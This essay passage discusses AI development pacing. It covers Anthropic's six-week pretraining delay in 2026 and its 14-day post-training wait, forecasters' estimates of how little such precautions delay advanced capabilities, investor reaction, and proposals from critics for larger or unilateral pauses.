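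Preparation can also make a later response less costly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Such tools would cost money even if nobody used them, but without them a government that wanted to slow development might have to choose between doing nothing and imposing a crude ban.

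A routine precaution avoids the problem of false alarms. If a company waits a fixed time after training each new model, nobody has to raise an alarm to start the wait, and nobody looks foolish if nothing turns out to be wrong.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows how hard it is to find a strong precaution that a company can take without giving up much. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

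Investors seemed untroubled by the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market next opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost, but it gives no sign of a large loss. Anthropic may have given up more by moving over 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

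The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's postponement of one training run would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is so short because Anthropic did not stop its research.

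Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law to make the wait 60 to 90 days. The wait targets the process that worries forecasters most, in which each model speeds up work on the next.

| Precaution | Estimated delay | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
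| 14-day wait after every advance | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every advance | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two milestones | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

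The last two estimates come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that researchers would keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's, because they come from the AI Futures Project's own model. All the estimates are very uncertain.

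Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If each six-week delay gains two to three days, it would take about 120 to 180 of them to gain one year. The effects wouldn't add up exactly, but the delay is clearly too weak for that purpose. Its weakness also makes it tolerable, because if it hardly slows Anthropic's research, the company loses much less than six weeks of its lead.

Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the learned values that make up the model) harder to steal, so the benefit depends on more than the number of days gained. In Davis's comparison with a householder, better locks are worth having even if they do not delay the burglar. But no one has published an estimate of how much safer the six weeks will make the model, so the overall benefit is hard to judge.

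A precaution that requires little sacrifice is also weak evidence of sincerity. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Outsiders could be sure the pause was real only by checking.

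Critics want AI development to slow much more. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. A much larger slowdown or a pause would cost Anthropic far more than a late training run, and the company could not do either every few months.

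Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop work on making models more capable, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals do not follow. Being able to resume limits what the company loses if the attempt fails, just as being able to send reservists home limits what a country loses by mobilizing for a false alarm. But it is hard to tell whether rivals have followed, and Irving warns that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

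The waiting period looks like a better precaution to repeat than the delay, because by Lifland's estimates, waiting even 14 days after each model gains several times as much as the single six-week pause. A longer wait would be a stronger precaution, but a company that adopted one alone would fall behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

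Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It could make that decision easier to check by stating publicly before January which security and alignment test results it requires to begin training.
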